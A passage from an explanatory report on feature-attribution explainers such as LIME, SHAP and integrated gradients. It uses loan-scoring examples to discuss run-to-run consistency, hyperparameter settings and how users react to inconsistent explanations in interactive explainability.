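# Consistent, hyperparameter-free explanation methods for interactive explainability

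## How explanation methods work, and what "consistent" means

Explainable artificial intelligence research builds tools that describe why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Many models, such as deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, carry out too many operations for a person to follow. Researchers call such a model a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but learn little from the steps in between. An explainer is a procedure that takes a trained model and an input and returns an explanation of the model's output. Interactive explainability uses explainers to answer questions in a conversation, so that a doctor or a loan officer can ask about a prediction in plain words and then follow up. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) set two goals for these explainers. They should return the same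 results when a query is repeated, and they should not require users to supply technical parameters.

Whether an explainer can meet those goals depends on what it computes, so it helps to take one small case through the common methods.

### One loan, four scores

A hypothetical lender uses a model that scores applicants between 0 and 1 based on two features, annual income and existing debt. The lender approves applicants who score 0.50 or above. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £12,000 scores 0.40, so the lender refuses the application. The loan officer cannot read the model's formula but can query it, and tries replacing the applicant's income and debt with those of a financially comfortable customer.

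| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 (applicant's) | £12,000 (applicant's) | 0.40 |
| £45,000 | £12,000 (applicant's) | 0.60 |
| £30,000 (applicant's) | £4,000 | 0.50 |
| £45,000 | £4,000 | 0.80 |

A feature attribution reduces results like these to a single number for each feature's contribution to the output, such as −0.25 for income and −0.15 for debt. There is more than one defensible way to calculate these numbers.

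### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The idea is that a model may be very complicated overall and still look roughly like a straight line close to one input. LIME finds that line in four steps:

1. Vary the input. LIME makes $N$ altered copies of the application. Each keeps a random selection of the applicant's own values and replaces the rest. For tabular data, according to Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, the replacement is either a random draw from some distribution or a fixed reference value.
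2. Query the model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Weight each copy by its distance $D$ from the original, using $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. The number $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which decides how near a copy must be to count.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores and return its coefficients as the attributions.

In symbols, LIME solves

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

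where $f$ is the black box, $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros recording which values the copy keeps, and $g$ is the linear model. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. In the version of Ribeiro and colleagues it rules out any explanation with more than $K$ features.

Two features allow only four possible copies, which are the rows of the table. If LIME uses each copy once and sets $D^2$ to the number of replaced values, a narrow kernel ($\sigma=0.5$) gives about −0.20 for income and −0.10 for debt, and a wide one ($\sigma=5$) gives about −0.25 and −0.15.

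If the draws are random and few, the explanation depends on which rows are drawn. A run that misses the second row fits its line to the other three and returns −0.30 for income and −0.10 for debt, so income appears to matter three times as much. A run that misses the third row returns −0.20 for each, so they appear to matter equally. Nobody would sample so few copies with two features, but thirty features allow more than a billion copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues drew 5,000 in the run they timed. They described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the distance weights. The weights shrink the influence of distant copies but don't affect which nearby copies a run draws. By 2022, Lakkaraju and colleagues included getting different results when a method is rerun among the known shortcomings of explanation methods.

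$N$, $\sigma$, $K$ and the replacement values are hyperparameters, which are settings the explainer needs that neither the model nor the input supplies. The seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws, is also a hyperparameter. Reusing a seed reproduces the same copies, and a new seed produces different ones.

### Shapley values

The second family of methods comes from game theory, where the problem was how to divide a profit among people who earned it together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. To pay one employee fairly, compare the profit with and without her for every possible group of colleagues, then take a weighted average of the differences. With features as employees, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

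$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the set of all features, $S$ ranges over every subset of $D$ that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The bracket is the change in output when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

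A model cannot run with a feature missing, though, so absent features need substitute values. The simplest way to supply them is a baseline, a single reference input whose values replace the missing ones. If the comfortable customer is the baseline, and both weights are one half, income gets ½(0.50 − 0.80) + ½(0.40 − 0.60) = −0.25. The same calculation gives debt −0.15. The two add up to −0.40, which is the applicant's score minus the baseline's.

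If the baseline is instead someone who also earns £30,000 but owes £4,000, income gets 0 and debt gets −0.10. Both answers are valid, because the applicant's income explains much of the gap to a richer customer but none of the gap to an equally paid one. The choice of baseline is "somewhat arbitrary", as Chen and colleagues put it, so many practitioners average the results over a set of reference inputs, called background data. With these two customers as background data, income and debt each get −0.125. Another variant fills in missing values only with ones typical of people who share the applicant's known values. Correlated features then share credit even when the model doesn't use all of them.

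Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought these ideas together under the name SHAP, now a family of explainers that compute or estimate Shapley values for a model's output. They also found a bridge to LIME. LIME's regression, run over all combinations of kept and replaced features, returns exactly the Shapley values if the penalty is zero and the distance kernel gives way to

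$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

with $M$ features, of which the copy keeps $|z'|$. There is no $\sigma$ in this formula, so one of LIME's awkward settings is gone, while the question of what replaces an absent feature stays open. So does the cost. The number of combinations doubles with each extra feature, and estimators that work for any model therefore sample them, which makes their output random. For some kinds of model an exact calculation is feasible.

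### Integrated gradients and counterfactuals

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients for models that have gradients, meaning rates at which the output changes as each feature changes. The method walks in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled in each feature:

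$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calls. The method uses no randomness, but the baseline and the number of steps are hyperparameters.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two features, the baseline is zero for both, and the input values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the feature with value 1, because it is the smaller one along the entire path from baseline to input, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

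A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, ideally as small as possible, that would have changed the decision, instead of giving attributions. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a person earning £30,000 a year is refused a loan they would have got on £45,000. Raising the invented applicant's income to £45,000 would also change the decision, with a score of 0.60, but so would cutting the debt to £4,000, with a score of 0.50. Which change is smaller depends on the distance measure used to compare changes in income and debt, which is also a setting.

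### Consistent, stable, faithful

An explainer is consistent if it gives the same explanation when someone repeats a query about the same model and input. It is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs. It is faithful if its explanations describe what the model actually does.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, turn the first two into measurements. For consistency they run the explainer $\mathcal{E}$ on one input with different seeds and average the distance between the original explanation and each of the $m$ reruns:

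$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl\lVert \mathcal{E}_0(x,f)-\mathcal{E}_j(x,f)\bigr\rVert_1$$

The two unlucky LIME runs above differ by 0.10 on income and 0.10 on debt, so their distance is 0.20. To measure stability, Dai and colleagues add a little random noise to the input and measure how much the explanation changes. If a random explainer uses a new seed for each run, its explanation will change even when the noise is zero, so the test also measures inconsistency.

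Faithfulness is harder to define. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that faithfulness comes in degrees because every explanation is an approximation that loses information. In the loan example, the exact Shapley values suggest that undoing the income effect would raise the score from 0.40 to 0.65, but the model's score for that application is 0.60. The mismatch arises because two Shapley values cannot preserve all the information in four model scores.

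An explainer can have any one of these properties without the other two, as some more invented cases show.

An explainer that is only consistent could scramble the digits of the application into a code and use the code to pick a reason from a list. It would always give the same application the same reason, but adding £1 to the income might change the reason to an unrelated one, and the explainer would never query the model.

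An explainer can be stable, giving similar applicants similar explanations, and still give the same applicant different explanations at different times. Suppose it picks one feature at random when the program starts each morning and names that feature to everybody. If it picks "income" on Monday and "debt" on Tuesday, all applicants get the same explanation on any one day, but an applicant who asks on both days hears two different ones.

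An explanation method can be faithful without being consistent. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone earning under £35,000 who has high debt or a missed payment, and decides everyone else's application only on years in their current job. The explainer picks at random one of the rules the applicant failed, so each explanation is true. But a low earner who failed both rules may be told about the debt today and the missed payment tomorrow, and at the threshold, someone earning £1 more may be told about their years in the job instead. Counterfactual explainers that pick at random among several valid changes behave similarly.

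Dai and colleagues argue that when one input gets very different explanations, it is unlikely that any of them is correct. This argument works well for estimates of a single defined quantity. If two runs put the same Shapley value at −0.20 and −0.30, at least one is off by 0.05 or more. The argument fails when several different explanations are all true, as in the last case. Inferring that an answer is correct because it repeats is more dangerous. Dai and colleagues imagine a user who requests an explanation several times and relies on it only if the answers agree, but the digit-scrambler would pass that check every time.

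### Other uses of the same words

Terminology varies across the literature. Knab and colleagues use "stability issue" to cover both small input changes and repeated runs. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, separates these properties but uses "continuity" for what this report calls stability. Only two of its 41 groups of metrics fully count towards consistency, and one of those measures sensitivity to hyperparameters, not whether repeating a query with the same settings gives the same explanation.

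The most confusing other use of "consistency" comes from SHAP. Lundberg and Lee use the word for the axiom that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, the feature's attribution must not fall. They prove that, for a given way of representing absent features, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy this axiom and two others. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) refers to the axiom in its title, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) mentions that game theorists call it monotonicity, which is a much clearer name. The axiom doesn't address whether repeated queries return the same explanation. Shapley values satisfy it by definition, but a sampled estimate of them can still differ from run to run.

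| Property | What varies | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The run | The explanation stays the same |
| Stable | The input, slightly | The explanation changes little |
| Faithful | Nothing; one compares explanation and model | They match |
| SHAP's "consistency" axiom | The model | An attribution does not fall when the feature's contribution grows |

### Two senses of "hyperparameter-free"

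Lakkaraju and colleagues ask for techniques that set hyperparameters without the user's intervention and also for explanations that are hyperparameter-free, which is a different requirement. An explainer is hyperparameter-free in the strong sense if it has no settings, so the model and the input determine the explanation. It is hyperparameter-free in the weak sense if a designer or an automatic rule has already chosen its settings, so the user never has to.

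The plain gradient of the output at the input satisfies the strong sense, because it needs no baseline, sample size or seed, but it can give no credit to a feature that affected the score. Suppose a score rises with income up to £40,000 and is flat above that. For an applicant on £80,000 the gradient is zero, so income gets no credit even though it raised the score. Sundararajan and colleagues use a case of the same shape to show that plain gradients break an axiom they call sensitivity, which says that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must receive some credit. They argue separately for using a baseline, on the grounds that people who blame a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it.

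Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions, since each defines importance through choices such as the reference input or the meaning of an absent feature. Fixing such a choice in a method's definition hides the setting from users, but the choice still affects the attributions. Chen and colleagues give an example that uses a baseline of all zeros. They apply a linear model to one man, coding his gender first as 0 and then as 1. The attribution for his gender changes from 0 to −10, although the two versions of the model are equivalent.

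The weak sense of consistency is easier to achieve, but it can amount to little. If a designer fixes the seed at 42, the explainer returns the same answer whenever a query is repeated on the same system, and the user never has to know that a seed exists. A seed of 43 might have given a different answer, which is why Dai and colleagues vary the seed when they measure consistency.

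## Why interactive explanations need consistency and fewer settings

The goals of repeatable answers and fewer settings grew out of interviews, although neither is on the list of requirements the interviews produced. Lakkaraju and colleagues held half-hour interviews with 26 people who regularly use explanation methods at work. Fourteen were doctors who also do research and work with models that diagnose diseases from diabetes to rare cancers. The other twelve were policy researchers who study models for financial decisions such as loan approvals.

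### What the practitioners asked for

All 26 participants valued getting some understanding of deep learning models from existing explanations, and 21 liked seeing which features pushed a prediction up or down. Most of their complaints were about how little they could do after receiving an explanation. They disliked being unable to hold a conversation (25 participants), follow up (24), or ask their own questions (23). Twenty-four also complained that they could not tell how accurate an explanation was. One of them said, "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!"

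Twenty-four of the 26 interviewees brought up interactive dialogue before the interviewers did. When the interviewers asked what such a dialogue would need, five requirements ranked highest.

| Requirement | Participants who agreed |
|---|---|
| Users need not learn or write commands to get an explanation | 24 of 26 |
| The system states how accurate the explanation is | 24 of 26 |
| The system keeps the context and allows follow-up questions | 23 of 26 |
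| The system answers in real time | 21 of 26 |
| The system decides which explanation method to run | 17 of 26 |

No row in the table covers getting the same answer twice or freedom from hyperparameters. The first and last rows come closest to the latter, but a system could meet the first row by letting people type "use a kernel width of 5" in plain English. The last row has the least support, and it is about choosing a method rather than the settings within one.

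Lakkaraju and colleagues derived the goals of consistency and fewer settings from known flaws in current explainers, particularly LIME and SHAP. Small changes to an input can change the explanation a lot. Settings such as LIME's kernel width and the number of altered copies of the input are hard to choose and can have large effects. Rerunning a method can give a different result, few metrics help decide when to disregard an explanation, and methods that query the model thousands of times are slow. Since a dialogue system would inherit these flaws, they advised designers to pursue both goals and to provide more accurate explanations with a measure of confidence.

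The interviews show that practitioners want explanations delivered in conversation, with their accuracy stated. The case for consistency and fewer settings is inferred from what a good conversation would require. Lakkaraju and colleagues spend only a few sentences on it, and much of the supporting argument comes from other work.

### Settings that users have no basis for choosing

All 26 participants had used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood how any other method worked. A user who doesn't understand the method has no grounds for preferring a kernel width of 0.5 to one of 5, even though that choice changed the attribution for income from about −0.20 to about −0.25 in the earlier loan example. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) add in *Why do explanations fail?* that users may not even know these settings exist.

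Specialists do not seem to have a good procedure either. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 14 people who had encountered conflicting explanations at work how they decided between them. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite algorithm. Five described no way of deciding, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. These people were choosing between methods, not settings, but a setting such as kernel width is surely harder to choose because it has no reputation to guide the choice.

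In the same study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the time, participants preferred one because it fitted their intuition better. A doctor who can adjust an explainer might likewise keep adjusting it until the explanation agrees with what she already believes. The explanation would then be useless for finding out whether the model works differently from how she assumed.

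This argument has a limit, because users can sensibly choose some settings themselves. The baseline determines who a loan applicant is compared with, and a loan officer may well have a view on whether that should be a typical approved customer or someone on the same income. It seems reasonable to ask the officer in plain words. The case for hiding the number of samples is much stronger than the case for hiding the choice of baseline.

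### Changed answers in a conversation

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit-risk model that refuses a loan to an applicant called Alice. SHAP's top three features for the refusal are her credit amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. A second run on the same model and application gives savings status, checking account status and credit history instead. The two lists have no features in common, even though the model's prediction is unchanged.

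A user who knows nothing about random sampling could reasonably take the second list as a retraction of the first. Even a much smaller change can look like a contradiction, because people tend to read attributions as rankings. When Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as disagreement between explanation methods, 21 mentioned different top features, 19 mentioned opposite signs and 18 mentioned a different order. If the top two features have attributions of −0.101 and −0.099, an error of a few thousandths can swap them and change which feature the user sees as most important.

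Follow-up questions make the problem harder to spot. Lakkaraju and colleagues expect users to ask whether the model relies on similar features in this case and the previous one, or how the explanation would change if they changed the data. To answer, the system must compare two explanations, and both may contain sampling error.

A small calculation gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose income contributes exactly −0.25 to each of two applicants' scores, and each run of the explainer is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of

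$$\sqrt{0.03^2+0.03^2}\approx 0.042$$

With normally distributed errors, the applicants will appear to differ by 0.05 or more about 24% of the time. A loan officer who makes five such comparisons, each with fresh runs, has roughly a 74% chance of seeing at least one difference of that size where none exists. The difference won't look like a contradiction, because the officer asked about two different people and would expect two different answers.

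Fixing the random seed makes both answers repeatable, and using the same seed for both applicants may cancel some of the error, but any false difference that remains will reappear every time the officer asks. Comparing applicants therefore requires estimates that have small errors as well as being repeatable.

### Reasons to act on or contest

The two lists could also lead Alice to different plans. She might ask for a smaller or shorter loan after seeing the first, or build up savings after seeing the second. An attribution doesn't guarantee that either plan would work, but she is likely to treat it as advice, and she can't sensibly follow advice that depends on when she asked.

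Alice may instead want to challenge the refusal. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) describes a decision as contestable when the person affected can examine the reasoning behind it, identify a specific point of disagreement and challenge the decision on that basis. Suppose Alice shows that the lender's record of her existing credit lines is wrong. If the lender reruns the explainer and credit lines are no longer on the list, her challenge no longer addresses a listed reason for the refusal. Because the explanations vary, a lender could also choose whichever one suits it.

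Leonelli argues that an institution with a duty to reason reproducibly should give no explanation rather than one that changes arbitrarily between similar cases, because the changing explanation only looks transparent. This argument about stability applies with more force when the case is identical, but Leonelli offers no data on what happens to applicants. Leonelli also doubts that a consistent version of LIME or SHAP would help, because anyone who challenges such an explanation is challenging a separately built approximation of the model. Leonelli instead proposes making decisions with a Bayesian network, a diagram of explicit probabilistic dependencies that experts specify in advance.

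The objection to post-hoc explanations is fair when the explanation is a loose linear approximation, but it doesn't apply to everything computed after the fact. If a lender's model refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and approves the same application at £45,000, that is a fact about the model, and the applicant can use it. She may be better off with several such facts, including how much debt she would need to clear. But she needs to get the same list when she comes back with a lawyer.

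### How people react to inconsistent answers

There is little direct evidence on how people react when one explainer gives different answers to the same question. Most of the relevant studies cover similar situations, such as disagreement between models or a chatbot that contradicts itself.

In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), learning-science experts rated consistency above other things they might need from explanations. They then judged three scenarios: small differences in explanation, large differences in explanation, and different predictions. Their trust in the models fell as the differences grew. They were more forgiving of human teaching assistants who disagreed, even when the information was the same. The practitioners in the 2022 interviews wanted to question a model as they would a colleague, but they might hold it to a stricter standard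 than a colleague once it started changing its reasons.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. Some participants became less confident when ChatGPT changed its answer, and they often asked more questions to resolve the conflict. One noticed that ChatGPT had changed the date of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, checked for three more rounds, and got the right answer. Others became more confident after seeing the same answer several times, although the digit-scrambler described earlier would also be consistent.

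In a follow-up experiment by Kim and colleagues with 308 people, participants agreed with a wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself. The contradictions were confined to three questions, and each one largely revealed the correct answer. For example, one response listed skin as containing more water than lungs, but then gave the water content as 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Two conflicting lists of SHAP features don't reveal the correct answer in this way, so they may not reduce agreement with wrong answers.

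*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the case of a repeated query. In the study, 252 people read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some people got passages that agreed, and others got passages that named different countries. Conflicting passages lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability. They also improved comprehension scores when the analysis controlled for other factors, such as the share of correct passages, but the improvement was significant only for people who read two passages, not three.

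Some people had the right answer before reading anything. Of the 19 who then saw only wrong passages, 18 switched to the wrong answer. Of the 16 who saw two wrong passages and one correct one, 11 switched. These groups are small, and the passages answered a factual question rather than describing how a model works. Still, the result suggests that visible inconsistency can protect people from believing a wrong answer, and that they lose this protection if a designer removes the inconsistency without improving the answer.

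### One answer or a reported spread

Some researchers would therefore rather show the variation than suppress it. Hwang and colleagues argue against presenting a single SHAP run as the explanation. They would run the explainer several times, summarise how much the results, especially the rankings, differ, and compare the differences with a random benchmark. They also warn that a method can vary less between runs yet move further from the result that the full background data would give. Bove and colleagues cite several other groups who treat instability as a kind of uncertainty that could help users if a system measured and displayed it. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) investigates whether showing people the explanation of a second model that disagrees with the first can reduce overreliance.

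This is a good objection to fixing a seed and presenting whatever comes out. It is a weaker objection to consistency, because a system can report a spread consistently. Take the explainer from the earlier calculation, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.03, and run it 25 times. If the errors average out to zero, the mean has a standard error of

$$\frac{0.03}{\sqrt{25}}=0.006$$

The system can then report that income contributed about −0.25 and that single runs mostly fell between −0.31 and −0.19. It can also report how often income ranked first. A new batch of 25 runs would produce slightly different figures, so the system should save the first batch or reuse its seeds to give the user the same summary, including the uncertainty, on every request. Lakkaraju and colleagues asked for both consistency and a measure of uncertainty, and pointed to BayesLIME, a version of LIME that attaches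 confidence values to its attributions, as an early step.

Repeated runs take time. In one setup that Hwang and colleagues tested, explaining 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per case. Five consecutive runs would take nearly fifty seconds per case, a long wait in a conversation, and 21 of the 26 practitioners wanted answers in real time.

A designer also has to decide which results the spread should cover. In the earlier loan example, income gets −0.25 against a comfortable customer and 0 against someone who earns the same as the applicant. Presenting this as "somewhere between −0.25 and 0" would be misleading, because the two numbers come from comparisons with different people and more sampling will not bring them together. The spread that Hwang and colleagues propose can also include results from retrained versions of the model. That helps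 a lender judge how far to trust its modelling process, but Alice needs reasons that apply to the one model that turned her down.

Little is known about whether people like Alice would understand a reported spread. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants relied on an AI system significantly more when they got counterfactual explanations with ranges of values than when they got no explanation. Counterfactuals with single values had no significant effect, and the advantage of ranges disappeared when the experimenters hid key features. However, those ranges covered feature values rather than differences between reruns, and people can rely on a system more without relying on it wisely. Hwang and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to communicate variation between runs to non-experts.

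## Which settings change an explanation

Before hiding an explainer's settings from users, a designer has to know what the settings are and how each one affects the explanation. More computing time removes the effect of some settings but not of others. For a few settings, two values give different explanations that are both correct, because they answer different questions.

### How to list the settings

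One way to find the settings is to follow a query from the model to the screen and write down every value that neither the model nor the input supplies. Six questions catch most of them:

1. Which output does the explainer explain: the score, the yes-or-no decision or something else?
2. What counts as one feature? In an image it may be a pixel or a superpixel, which is a group of neighbouring pixels that look alike. In a table it may be a column or a range of values within a column.
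3. What replaces an absent feature?
4. How far from the input does the explainer look?
5. How many samples or steps does it use, and which seed?
6. What happens to the numbers before the user sees them?

The processing that follows an explainer's output is easy to overlook. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that detect disease and damage in photographs of grain. Many explainers return one map for each colour channel, and a program has to merge the three. Averaging them keeps the signs, but taking the largest absolute value discards them, so a pixel that counted against the diagnosis looks the same as one that counted for it. Naming only the top three features in a dialogue system is a similar choice.

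Sarpong and Commey give a more formal list of the five choices that define a feature attribution: what a feature's absence means, the reference input, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of altered copies, and, for methods that pass credit backwards through a neural network, the quantity that the layers conserve. Someone building a system also has to record how the program computes the attribution, including sample sizes and seeds.

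Settings can interact, so varying them one at a time may miss some of their effects. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of explainer, which traces a prediction back to individual training examples. They found that changing one setting made some of these methods much more sensitive to another.

### Three kinds of setting

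A computational setting, such as the number of samples or integration steps, controls how closely the explainer approximates the quantity it is defined to compute. As that number grows, the explanation approaches that quantity. The random seed is also a computational setting because its influence fades as the number of samples grows.

A scale setting, such as the kernel width in LIME or the number of superpixels in an image, controls the size of the regions or features used in an explanation. A wider kernel describes the model over a broader region. Because explanations with different kernel widths describe different regions, none is a rougher version of another, and there is no correct value for them to approach.

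A question-defining setting changes what the explanation is about. The baseline is the main example.

The table below sorts the settings of six explainers, two of which are new here. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the model's gradients over them. Occlusion slides a blank patch across an image and records how much the model's score changes at each position.

| Explainer | Computational | Scale | Question-defining |
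|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Number of copies, seed | Kernel width, number of superpixels or bins, number of features kept | Replacement values, output explained |
| SHAP | Number of feature combinations, number of background rows, seed | Number of superpixels, for images | Baseline or source of background data, meaning of absence, output explained |
| Integrated gradients | Number of steps | None in the basic method | Baseline, path, output explained |
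| SmoothGrad | Number of noisy copies, seed | Amount of noise | Output explained |
| Occlusion | Distance between patch positions | Patch size | Colour of the patch, output explained |
| Counterfactual search | Number of search steps, starting points, seed | Strength of the preference for changing few features | Distance measure, target outcome, features allowed to change |

Refining a method can add to its settings. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the straight path of integrated gradients with one that brings in an image's coarse structure before its fine detail. The change is meant to make the map less noisy, but the new path needs an overlap parameter, which the paper sets to 0.4. When the parameter is 1, the method is the same as ordinary integrated gradients.

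### Settings that more computing can fix

Suppose a model predicts a shop's takings by multiplying the price of an item, $x_1$, by the number sold, $x_2$. On one day the shop sells three items at £2, so $f(2,3)=6$. The baseline is a day when the price was £1 and nobody bought anything, $(1,0)$, which gives takings of 0. If a program approximates integrated gradients by averaging the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points, ending at the input, it returns

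$$\text{price: }\frac{3(m+1)}{2m}\qquad\qquad\text{number sold: }3+\frac{3(m+1)}{2m}$$

The attributions are 1.575 and 4.575 with 20 steps, and 1.505 and 4.505 with 300 steps. They approach 1.5 and 4.5 as the number of steps increases. The program can also detect the error without involving the user, because exact attributions must add up to the change in output. With 20 steps they add up to 6.15, but the true change is 6. A matching total doesn't guarantee that each attribution is right, since errors can cancel, but a mismatch is a reliable sign that the program needs more steps.

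In practice, the extra computation from using more steps is often tolerable. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compares step counts for a text classifier and settles on 300.

The number of rows in the background data is a computational setting, but the group of people or cases they come from defines the question. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026) tests the number of rows with a SHAP explainer on a model of an alternative to cement. Increasing the number from 50 to 100, 150 and 200 barely changed the sizes or ranking of the attributions, whether the model had 7 features or 23. These were overall attributions for the model, and those for a single query could need more rows to become stable.

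Computing time usually determines the number of rows. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) used 100 rows in its experiments because the SHAP software warns that it may run slowly above that number. It tried both choosing the rows at random and summarising the training data by clustering. Hwang and colleagues found that random selection adds variation between runs.

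### Kernel width

Kernel width is the scale setting with the most evidence against it. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME with three kernel widths to explain one prediction of a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, trained on data about wines. LIME ranked the features differently at 0.75, which they give as its default for tabular data, than at 100. At 0.1 every coefficient was zero, so the explanation gave no feature any influence on the prediction.

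The zeros come from LIME's distance weights. For a copy at distance 1 from the input, they are:

| Kernel width $\sigma$ | Weight of a copy at distance 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about $4\times10^{-44}$ |
| 0.75 | about 0.17 |
| 100 | about 0.9999 |

At the narrowest width, almost all the weight falls on the original input, because narrowing the kernel does not create any copies closer to it. The regression then has, in effect, one data point, which a flat line fits perfectly.

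Gaudel and colleagues changed this in their own method, S-LIME, which draws copies at distances that match the kernel width and weights them equally. As the width shrinks, the coefficients approach the model's gradient at the input, but that gradient is not always useful. A random forest's output is flat except for sudden jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and S-LIME also returns zeros once the width is small enough. S-LIME doesn't work for text because it needs features that can take in-between values.

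At the other extreme, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that LIME's coefficients stabilise as the width grows, because all the weights approach 1. Between the extremes, a coefficient can change sign, so a feature that counts in favour of a prediction at one width can count against it at another. The paper recommends using a large width. This avoids the zeros and the sign changes, but it gives up explaining the model close to one input, which was the reason for having a kernel.

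Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, got better results from narrow kernels. They simulated data in which the outcome is 1 only if two features both exceed −⅓. When the second feature is below that threshold, changing the first has no effect, so a local explanation should give the first feature little or no credit. Of the five kernel widths they tried, from 0.2 to 3.2 times the typical distance between data points, the narrower ones recovered this pattern more clearly, while LIME's default settings tended to miss it.

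Bladen and colleagues could recognise the better width because they had written the rule that generated the data. Someone explaining an unfamiliar black box has no such rule to check against. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes a trade-off on a toy dataset with a single variable, where a wider kernel makes repeated runs agree more but the linear model fit the black box less closely. On the wine data, the fit was also poor at very narrow widths, so a designer can't assume that a narrower kernel gives a more faithful explanation.

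Even the size of a coefficient depends on the width. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) derives LIME's coefficients mathematically and warns against reading much into their values. It also shows that some widths can give a coefficient of zero to a feature that is important to the prediction.

In 2020 *BayLIME* stated that there was no effective way to find the best kernel settings. Bladen and colleagues still found no widely accepted criterion for choosing these settings, although researchers have proposed automatic rules.

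### An early measurement across seven methods

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how settings affect explanations of image classifiers. They tested seven attribution methods, including LIME, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and occlusion, on 1,735 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They used four classifiers, which were the ordinary GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 networks and a "robust" version of each, trained to ignore small deliberate changes to the pixels.

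Their simplest experiment shows that no single patch size is correct, because the right size depends on the size of the object, which is not an input to the explainer. They placed a tennis ball on a black background and ran occlusion with patches from 5 to 53 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels across, patches of 29 pixels or less produced a blank map, because hiding a small part of the ball hardly changed the score. When the ball was 19 pixels across, large patches highlighted an area bigger than the ball.

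Bansal and colleagues then measured how settings changed three scores for judging explanations. The localization score measures how well the map picks out the main object. The deletion score measures how fast the model's confidence falls as a program blanks out the highest-rated pixels, and the insertion score measures how fast it rises as the program adds them to a blank image. Changing the patch size from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 barely changed how the maps looked, but the localization scores varied by about 10% of their mean.

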